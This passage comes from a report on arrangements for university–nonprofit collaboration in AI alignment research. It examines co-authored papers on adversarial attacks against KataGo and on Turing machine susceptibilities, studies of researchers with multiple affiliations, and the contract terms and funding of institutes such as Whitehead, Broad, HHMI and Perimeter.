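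KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary then almost always lost, but further training made it effective again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns improving over nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, replaced KataGo's type of neural network.

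| Version of the Go program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on the trick, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on the trick, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on the trick, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

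Every defense failed against a newly trained adversary. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs searched different numbers of positions. The defenses did make attacks require more computation, and Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

Five of the first paper's 11 authors listed FAR.AI as an affiliation, though it was four months old when the preprint appeared. Two of those five also listed a university, including Adam Gleave, who listed Berkeley. Tony Wang of MIT invented and programmed the main search method for the attack and ran many of the experiments. Michael Dennis of Berkeley devised the board position that inspired the project. FAR.AI's staff ran further experiments and built defenses, while Gleave managed the project and wrote the core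 of the paper. Two Berkeley professors, Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell, provided an unspecified amount of "guidance and general feedback".

Both sides contributed. FAR.AI would have needed another search method without Wang, and the university researchers would have needed more programmers and a manager without FAR.AI, but this doesn't prove that either side would have failed alone. Training the second adversary took 2,223 processor-days, or 64 processors running for about 35 days, which a well-equipped university laboratory could probably have managed. The contribution statement mentions a computing cluster that Gleave helped to manage, but not who owned or paid for it.

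FAR.AI did more of the work on the second paper than on the first. Tom Tseng, a FAR.AI employee, wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments, while Wang, Pelrine and Gleave advised. The nonprofit's share also grew over time at Timaeus, but in this collaboration the university researchers remained involved. FAR.AI paid Tseng, Gleave and Euan McLean from its unrestricted funds. Wang and Pelrine had separate funding, so no single institution had to pay everyone.

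### Looking for a joint project from the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds both universities and nonprofits, so it seems a likely source of joint theory papers. UK AISI described three of the funded projects when it announced the awards, and none of them pairs a university department with a nonprofit, although others on the full list may do so. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, but it is an experimental paper. The awards date only from February 2026, so many of the projects may not have produced papers yet.

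The closest theory paper is the one on Turing machines by Resolution and Melbourne researchers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, funded it. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, but its funding of this paper is not evidence about the Alignment Project's own grants.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a table of rules as it reads symbols on a tape. Snikkers and colleagues wanted to know whether measurements of how a machine responds to small errors could reveal the method it uses. Two machines can give the same answers by different methods, so comparing their answers would not be enough to identify the method.

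In their main example, a machine reads a string made only of As and Bs or only of 0s and 1s, and accepts it if it contains an A or a 0. Between the start and the final decision, the machine can pass through two states. One machine uses the first state only for strings it accepts and the second only for strings it rejects. Another sends accepted and rejected strings through both.

To tell such machines apart, the researchers used a quantity called susceptibility. They allowed small random errors in a machine's rules and measured the loss, which is how far the machine's answers then fell from the right ones. The susceptibility of a rule to a string is how much the average loss linked to that rule changes when the string becomes slightly more common among the inputs. A susceptibility matrix is a table of these values, with a row for each string and a column for each rule.

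They proved that if a machine separates accepted strings from rejected ones, the part of its matrix that links accepted strings to the rules on the reject side has a rank of at most two, so every row is a combination of the same two patterns. The same is true of the part that links rejected strings to the rules on the accept side. A second theorem, on symmetry, states that if swapping certain symbols and states leaves the machine unchanged, swapping the corresponding rows and columns leaves the matrix unchanged.

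The researchers then estimated the matrices of 38,019 simple machines that gave the right answers on a set of test strings. The machines that kept accepted and rejected strings apart formed a distinct cluster. In this set, exactly those machines had low-rank matrices, which is a stronger result than the theorem.

The paper's first page lists Billy Snikkers of Resolution and Salazar of Melbourne as equal contributors, but it does not show who proved the theorems and who ran the experiments. ARIA's money and Salazar's scholarship supported different parts of the team. Since Resolution supplied its own mathematicians and the machines were tiny, either side could plausibly have done a version of the project alone. The university's clearest contribution was a research student, whom a nonprofit cannot enroll.

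UK AISI has the records to run a stronger test. It shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60, so it could count the partnerships between universities and nonprofits in the funded and rejected groups. In two years, it could check which of them had published a joint result.

### Larger studies of researchers with two affiliations

Joint papers are different from joint jobs. A professor and an engineer can write a paper together while each has one employer, and a professor with two posts can write a paper alone. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2021), the largest study of researchers with more than one affiliation, covers more than 22 million journal articles by over 15 million authors in 40 countries. The share of authors who listed more than one institution rose from about 10 percent in 1996 to 16 percent in 2019.

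Almost a third of articles in 2019 had at least one author with multiple affiliations. This share is high partly because most articles have several authors. If 16 percent of authors had multiple affiliations and were spread at random across papers, 1 − 0.84² = 29 percent of two-author papers would include at least one.

Multiple affiliations increased in every field, and more strongly in high-impact journals, according to TUM's *Research on the rise of multiple institutional affiliations*. About 60 percent of them linked two academic institutions. The other 40 percent would include hospitals, companies and government laboratories as well as nonprofits, so the figure is a poor guide to how common joint posts between universities and nonprofits are.

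Hottenrott and colleagues connect the timing of the rise in multiple affiliations to more competitive funding, such as national programs that give extra money to selected universities. In *The global rise in academic authors reporting multiple institutional affiliations* (2021), their summary for a London School of Economics blog, they link much of the rise to research assessments introduced in the mid-2000s. A university that governments judge by its publications has a reason to offer a second post to productive researchers who work elsewhere. But international collaboration was also growing, so the timing alone does not prove that assessments caused the rise.

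The figures also cannot show whether a second post improves research. The stronger growth in high-impact journals could mean that second posts help researchers do better work, or that successful researchers receive more offers. An affiliation may be a half-time job with a laboratory or an honorary title. The Embassy of Good Science's *The Rise of Octopus Affiliation* discusses calls for publishing bodies to write guidelines against misleading use of multiple affiliations.

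No comparable study appears to cover AI researchers who split their time between a university and a nonprofit. A study based only on journals would miss much of their work, because many alignment papers appear at conferences or as preprints. Researchers could use those papers instead, but they would also need employment records to learn how much time each author spent at each institution.

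## Independent institutes tied to universities in basic science

Biologists and physicists have held posts at both universities and independent institutes for decades. In four well-known arrangements, the university controls professorships and degrees, while the institute pays for much of the research. Three of the institutes have outlived their namesake donors, Edwin "Jack" Whitehead, Eli Broad and Howard Hughes. An alignment institute could copy most of the contract terms from these arrangements, but would also need funding that lasts much longer than a typical alignment grant.

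| | Whitehead Institute | Broad Institute | Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) | Perimeter Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | MIT | MIT, Harvard and Harvard's hospitals | Dozens of universities and research organizations | Waterloo and other Ontario universities |
| Who employs the scientists | Whitehead pays salaries and research costs | Professors keep their university or hospital posts; Broad employs the staff | HHMI | Perimeter employs its own faculty and shares others with universities |
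| Who grants tenure | MIT and Whitehead | The home university | The host university | The university for shared faculty, Perimeter for its own |
| Who owns inventions | Whitehead, sometimes with MIT | Broad, MIT and Harvard, often jointly | The host university | Unclear for shared faculty |
| Who admits doctoral students | MIT | The universities | The host university | The universities |
| What the university gets | $7.5 million endowment | Shared use of laboratories and staff | Rent for laboratory space | Half of a professor's salary for six years, in one case |
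| Main commitment | $35 million building, $5 million a year, then an endowment | $200 million, then a $400 million endowment | Endowment of more than $20 billion | C$170 million from its founder, plus government money |

### The Whitehead Institute and MIT

Jack Whitehead, the largest stockholder in the cosmetics company Revlon, spent more than a decade looking for a leading university that would accept an independent biomedical institute beside it. In 1980 he was talking to at least three universities.

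Joshua Lederberg, president of Rockefeller University in New York, wanted as little formal connection with the Whitehead Institute as possible unless it was subordinate to the university, according to the university's *New Possibility for Whitehead Institute* (1980). Rockefeller's officers considered charging rent for the land and asking for the building or the endowment to pass to the university after 20 or 30 years.

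On October 9, 1980, Whitehead met MIT's leaders in the afternoon and had dinner with the dean of Harvard Medical School. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and Nobel laureate who became the Whitehead Institute's first director, attended both. In a memo the next day, Whitehead (1980) noted that MIT had no objection to an independent board and would like one or two seats on it. Most of the MIT meeting was about where to put the building. Whitehead offered MIT's biologists about a quarter of it in return for a site. MIT's leaders were more nervous about sites near the center of campus than at its edge.

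Harvard's dean was more concerned with who would choose the professors. Nearly all senior scientists at the institute would also be professors at the medical school, and Harvard would insist on its normal search for each of them. Whitehead thought this would give Harvard "virtual power of selection", but he agreed to it as a form of quality control because Baltimore found it acceptable. Baltimore had worried that the institute would disrupt MIT's salaries. According to Whitehead's memo on a third meeting that day, Whitehead assured him that he was generally opposed to paying scientists more than they would get at MIT.

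The choice of professors became a public dispute at MIT in 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility* reported that critics feared the institute's scientists might get special treatment in tenure decisions or feel more loyal to the institute than to MIT. The provost, Francis Low, admitted difficulties but thought the benefits outweighed them. The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (1)* (1981) said MIT would reportedly have preferred to receive the money without the institute. MIT's governing body approved the plan that December despite dissent, and the two sides signed an agreement in 1982.

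Under the terms that lasted, the institute and MIT's biology department jointly appoint the institute's faculty, called Members, but the institute alone is responsible for their salaries and research (Whitehead Institute, 2025). The Harvard Crimson reported in the early 1980s that Members would have tenure at both institutions. Joint appointment answers the fear about tenure reasonably well, because a donor's institute cannot put someone into an MIT department that does not want them. A contract can do less about Members' loyalty, since the institute pays their whole salary.

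The institute also supports young scientists without making them professors. Its Fellows skip the postdoc and run their own laboratories. In December 2025 it listed five Fellows and 19 Members, including four of its founding Members.

Whitehead had originally promised to replace his yearly $5 million with a $100 million endowment before his death, which would provide the same income at a 5 percent annual payout. doc.surf's *Whitehead Institute* puts the endowment at $715.8 million in 2024. At a more cautious 4 percent, that would produce $28.6 million a year, or about $1.5 million per Member, although some of that money has to pay for the building and the Fellows. Federal grants won by Members also supply a large part of the research money.

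In an MIT business school thesis, *Establishing a successful biomedical research institute*, Kong (2002) called the institute's relationship with MIT "symbiotic and productive". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the institute's candidates ever had an advantage in tenure decisions, because the committees' discussions are private.

### The Broad Institute's move to independence

The Broad Institute took the opposite route, starting inside the universities and becoming independent six years later. Harvard Magazine's *Genomic Joint Venture* (2003) reported that Harvard, its hospitals, MIT and the Whitehead Institute planned a $300 million institute to apply knowledge of the human genome to medicine.

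Some Harvard professors objected. Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist, worried that so much money was going to a project without a clear research plan. According to Harvard Magazine, others feared that the institute would attract donations that departments would otherwise have received. Stuart Schreiber, one of the institute's founders, replied that it would give departments new capabilities and students new places to work. Nobody knows what the donors would have given to an ordinary department, so it is hard to tell whether the fears about donations were justified.

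Eli and Edythe Broad gave the Broad Institute $100 million in 2003 to test the idea, another $100 million in 2005 and a $400 million endowment in 2008, according to Broad Institute's *Eli and Edythe L. Broad announce $400 million endowment*. The endowment paid for the institute's change to a permanent charity, which took effect on July 1, 2009. The institute received the first $100 million of the endowment that day, according to Broad Foundation's *World's Leading Genomic Medicine Institute Accepts First $100 Million Installment* (2009). If the first grants had gone badly, the donors could have stopped after $100 million or $200 million, and the professors would still have had their university jobs.

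Until then the institute had been administratively part of MIT, although Harvard and MIT governed it together and shared its overhead, according to The Scientist. Its director, Eric Lander, added a post at Harvard Medical School to his MIT one and told The Harvard Crimson that he was now "50-50 in both institutions". The founders cared a lot about this balance. When one university administers a shared center, people at the other can easily see it as belonging to the first.

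McBride reported in *Broad Institute Will Sever Administrative—Not Research—Ties with MIT and Harvard* that professors would keep their university appointments when the institute became independent, while staff employed by Harvard or MIT would become employees of the new charity. The institute could therefore hire engineers and laboratory scientists on its own terms without asking any professor to give up tenure. Its board includes the presidents of both universities, along with executives, investors and scientists from elsewhere, according to the Broad Institute's *Board of Directors*.

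Most of the Broad's scientists are only loosely attached to it. According to MIT, the Broad has 23 core professors, whose main laboratories are at the institute, and more than 350 associate members, whose laboratories are at a university or hospital. Even the core professors teach at their home institutions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI also has many affiliated professors, but it has no permanent technical staff comparable to the Broad's for them to work with.

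Sharing inventions among three institutions could have been a serious problem, because the institute's researchers helped develop CRISPR, a lucrative gene-editing method. The institutions addressed this in the operating agreement they signed on the day the institute became independent. Editas Medicine's *License Agreement* (2016), a public copy of a 2014 contract with a biotechnology company, covers some patents owned jointly by MIT and the Broad and others owned by all three institutions. MIT and Harvard had made the Broad their only agent for licensing both groups, so the company did not need a separate contract with each owner. Harvard itself licensed the patents that it alone owned.

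### Howard Hughes scientists at other people's universities

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) employs leading biomedical scientists, called Investigators, who keep their faculty posts and laboratories at a host university. HHMI pays their full salary and benefits. Investigators serve seven-year terms, which HHMI can renew indefinitely after a successful review, and each receives about $11 million over a term.

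The host institution signs a collaboration agreement with HHMI before HHMI appoints its first scientist there. HHMI says the agreement mainly covers the scientists' dual status, laboratory space, the fees HHMI pays for that space, and inventions. The university receives rent and no longer has to pay the professor's salary, which makes the arrangement more generous than many foundation grants. The host remains responsible for laboratory safety and regulatory compliance, according to HHMI's *Research at Institutions Other Than the Host Institution*.

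HHMI Investigators must spend at least 75 percent of their professional time on research, which leaves at most 10 hours of a 40-hour week for teaching, committees and running a department. HHMI's *Administrative Service, Leadership Roles, and Salary Supplementation* lets Investigators chair a department, and the university can pay them up to a third of their HHMI salary for doing so. But HHMI considers a dean's job incompatible with the post, and it generally does not approve executive jobs at other nonprofits. A mathematician who wanted to direct an alignment nonprofit would therefore face rules about as strict at HHMI as at Stanford.

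HHMI's field offices do much of the administration for Investigators, helping them buy equipment, manage budgets and hire staff, much as BERI does for university groups. A laboratory usually contains both HHMI and university employees, so universities can evidently accept different pay and benefits within the same laboratory.

HHMI's handling of inventions would probably have prevented the dispute in *Stanford v. Roche*. HHMI's *Intellectual Property Guide for Host Institutions* (2023) describes the sequence:

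1. Scientists and staff assign their future inventions to HHMI when it hires them, and confirm the assignment after each invention.
2. HHMI transfers its rights to the host university and keeps a free, permanent license to use the invention for research.
3. The university decides whether to patent the invention and negotiates any licenses.

The university gets the patent even though it did not employ the inventor. It cannot transfer ownership without approval from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), and a company's license cannot require an HHMI laboratory to disclose results before they are public.

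When an Investigator fails a review, HHMI keeps paying the salary, the research budget and rent to the host for two more years. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*, the budget stays at the same level, and the scientist can carry forward up to $500,000 of unspent money. A newly appointed Investigator can normally count on about nine years of support, and still has a faculty post afterward. Under HHMI's *Laboratory Head Transfers*, a scientist can also take the money to another university if the new host signs an agreement and offers a tenure-track post.

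### Perimeter's theorists and the University of Waterloo

The Perimeter Institute is the closest of the four to alignment theory, because its researchers are theoretical physicists who mostly need time and colleagues. Mike Lazaridis, who co-founded the company that made the BlackBerry, launched it in Waterloo, Ontario, and gave it $170 million, according to Research Money's *Why PMs love to visit PI*.

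The Perimeter Institute never relied on that gift alone. The Canadian and Ontario governments have been major funders from the start, and philanthropy pays for just over a third of the operating budget. In one recent round, Perimeter received C$36 million over three years from Ontario and C$34.4 million over five years from Canada, or almost C$19 million a year while both grants run. Perimeter has survived for 25 years partly on grants of ordinary length that governments kept renewing.

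Perimeter Institute had 27 full research faculty and 20 associates in 2024–25, by its own count. It offers its own tenure, so a physicist can have a permanent job there without a university's approval. Associates are professors at a nearby university who spend part of their time at Perimeter. Doctoral students have to enroll at a university, usually Waterloo, which awards the degree.

University of Waterloo and Perimeter Institute's *Tenure Track Faculty Position in Machine Learning for Mathematical & Quantum Physics* (2023) describes a joint post in which the new professor would belong to Waterloo's applied mathematics department and spend 50 percent of their time at Perimeter. The mathematician who wanted to spend half of each week at an alignment nonprofit was looking for almost exactly this arrangement, and it was available to an assistant professor. The two institutions have also advertised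 a joint post in AI, theoretical physics and mathematical foundations, so a machine learning theorist could already fit the scheme.

The financial terms are clearer for a similar post at the University of Guelph, about half an hour's drive away. The university's *Assistant Professor in Physics, Guelph and Waterloo, Ontario, Canada* offers a tenure-track post combined with an associate position at Perimeter. The professor splits their time equally between the two and teaches less than usual. Perimeter pays half the salary for six years, along with a stipend and money for research and travel. After a successful review, the university expects the professor to spend one day a week at Perimeter and the rest at Guelph.

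If the salary were C$140,000, Perimeter's half would cost C$420,000 over six years. Guelph gets a physicist for half the salary during those years and presumably pays most or all of it afterward. Perimeter gets half of a young theorist's time without committing to fund a whole career. A university would probably accept this arrangement only in a subject it expected to keep teaching.

### Simons and Arc

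The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing almost entirely avoids the problem of permanent posts. It opened at UC Berkeley in 2012 with a $60 million grant from the Simons Foundation. Each semester it brings together computer scientists and mathematicians who work on a chosen subject, and most of them then return to their own universities. Visiting professors usually need only a sabbatical or a semester's leave, and nobody has to agree on tenure or divide a salary.

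A semester is long enough to start a collaboration but usually too short to finish difficult theory or build a large experiment. The Simons Institute could help alignment theorists find each other, as it did with a 2025 workshop on safety guarantees for language models, but it would not give them doctoral students or engineers.

The Arc Institute, a biomedical nonprofit in Palo Alto, combines features of the Broad and HHMI. It launched in December 2021 with more than $650 million and partnerships with Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. Its core investigators work at Arc on renewable eight-year terms and can hold faculty posts at a partner university. Doctoral students from that university can join their laboratories. Arc also has technology centers with professional scientists and engineers, who have helped build large AI models of DNA.

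Arc's first eight-year terms have not ended, so it is too early to know whether the arrangement will last. But Stanford was able to make such an agreement despite its strict rules on outside research.

### Clauses that recur

In November 1980, David Baltimore met with Rockefeller University scientists to discuss what an institute and its host university would have to agree on. The university's *Tentative Agenda for Meeting on Whitehead Institute* lists governance, appointments, salaries, doctoral students, services and patents. Partnerships of this kind that have lasted handle most of these issues in similar ways.

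- *University approval of professors.* The institute cannot create a university professorship by itself. MIT's biology department helps to choose Whitehead's Members, and HHMI requires scientists who move to have a tenure-track post at the new university.
- *A named payer.* Whitehead and HHMI pay the whole salary. Where two institutions share it, as at Perimeter and Guelph, the terms fix the share and the number of years.
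- *University enrollment for students.* Doctoral students work at the institute or in its laboratories, but the university admits them and awards their degrees.
- *Something for the university.* MIT received $7.5 million for unforeseen costs, HHMI's hosts receive rent, and Guelph receives half a salary.
- *One route for inventions.* HHMI sends its scientists' inventions to the host, and the Broad licenses patents on behalf of its co-owners. Either way, a company knows whom to ask.
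- *A minority voice in governance.* MIT asked for one or two seats on Whitehead's board, and the presidents of Harvard and MIT sit on the Broad's. HHMI, which works with dozens of universities, relies on contracts instead.
- *A slow exit.* HHMI gives two years of support after a failed review. Perimeter's share of a Guelph professor's time falls to one day a week after six years, instead of ending suddenly.

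These institutes follow no common rule on pay. Whitehead meant to match MIT's salaries, while HHMI has used a single pay scale for all its host institutions since 2018. An alignment nonprofit that pays well above academic rates would have more trouble matching its host university's salaries, because a professor who moved half of their time to the nonprofit could earn much more than a colleague.

HHMI's contracts also do not offer a model for handling information hazards. Its policies favor publication, and HHMI's *Funding Arrangements with Nonprofit Individual and Governmental Sources Host based Sites* treats limits on a laboratory's right to publish as a reason for concern about outside funding. An alignment institute would have to add its own clause on dangerous results.

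### Would this work for alignment theory?

Theoretical research costs less than biology. In a hypothetical budget, a group would spend $1 million a year: $250,000 on a professor (including benefits), $200,000 on two postdocs, $250,000 on an engineer, $250,000 on computing and $50,000 on rent. The computing budget could rise quickly if the theorists rely on AI models. Even so, ten such groups would need no animal facilities or chemistry laboratories, and several universities could house them in existing offices.

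The larger difference is how long the money lasts. An endowment that pays out a fraction r each year must be S/r to support spending of S forever. Ten groups that cost $10 million a year would need $250 million at 4 percent. To pay for only T years, a donor needs

S × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r,

if the unspent money earns r after inflation. For ten years at 4 percent, this is about $81 million, a third of the price of a permanent endowment and half of Coefficient Giving's full grant to Resolution.

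Ten years of funding may be enough if the university provides the permanent part of the job. HHMI's scientists take seven-year terms without great risk because they keep their faculty posts. The university would then have to find the salary from year 11. Ten universities with one professor each could manage $250,000 a year apiece, but a single mathematics department with all ten would have to find $2.5 million a year. This is a good reason to copy HHMI and spread the posts, although the theorists would see less of each other than they would at Whitehead or Perimeter.

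The small number of senior people also favors HHMI's approach. Whitehead could recruit from a large MIT biology department, and Perimeter can choose among physicists worldwide. Far fewer established mathematicians work on alignment, and several of the best known have already joined Resolution. A new institute that needed 20 professors would probably have to take them from existing groups. A university's normal search would make hiring harder, because a committee of mathematicians might not value papers on alignment. Joint posts in neighboring subjects, like Waterloo's in AI and physics, would attract more candidates whom a department already knows how to judge. Some of them might then do little alignment research, so the institute would have to review candidates' research plans as carefully as the department reviews their mathematics.

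Researchers who expect decisive AI progress within a few years have a stronger objection. MIT gave its approval fourteen months after its leaders first met with Whitehead. If only three years remained, a negotiation that long would take up almost 40 percent of them. An endowment would be even less suitable, because most of its income would arrive too late. People who expect such rapid progress should prefer to hire researchers directly, as Resolution does.

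Joint posts could still be useful on short timescales. A funder could sign general agreements with several universities now, as HHMI does with its hosts, and add professors later without starting negotiations again. A professor who keeps the same office and students can start work much sooner than one who has to move. And if progress is slower than expected, the posts will still exist.

### Proposals that failed and institutes that were absorbed

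Whitehead, the Broad, HHMI and Perimeter all survived, so the clauses they share may have little to do with their success. Failed institutes might have had the same clauses but less money or weaker scientists. Kong attributed Whitehead's success to good scientists, its endowment, its tie to a top university, sound decisions, its location and a friendly culture. A study of one successful institute cannot show which of these mattered most.

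Whitehead's plans for an institute had already stalled at similar stages before 1980, according to Rockefeller's memo, and his talks with Rockefeller and Harvard also failed. He offered roughly the same money each time, so a large endowment was not enough to produce an institute. Rockefeller's reluctance to share appointments may have hurt its chances. But Harvard wanted much the same control over professors that MIT eventually got, so that demand cannot explain why Whitehead chose MIT. Baltimore already worked at MIT, which may have mattered more than any of the terms.

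The genome center that the Whitehead Institute and MIT ran jointly under Lander was a leading contributor to the sequencing of the human genome. It became the core of the Broad Institute, so its research and many of its staff continued, but Whitehead lost its largest project. An institute that shares people with a university can lose a whole team when a bigger donor offers to fund a separate institute for them.

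An endowment does not always keep an institute independent. Edwin Land, the co-founder of Polaroid, started the Rowland Institute for Science in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1980 as a private, endowed research organization. It became part of Harvard in 2002, and Harvard used it to support young scientists on fixed terms. Rowland was not a hybrid before the merger, so its history offers little evidence about shared professorships.

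Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is a closer comparison for alignment research. It had no separate legal body that could employ researchers during the hiring freeze. MIT could refuse to make somebody a professor, but it could not freeze all hiring at the Whitehead Institute. Comparing the two institutes does not isolate the effect of the contract terms, because the Oxford institute also had poor relations with its host and Whitehead had a far larger endowment.
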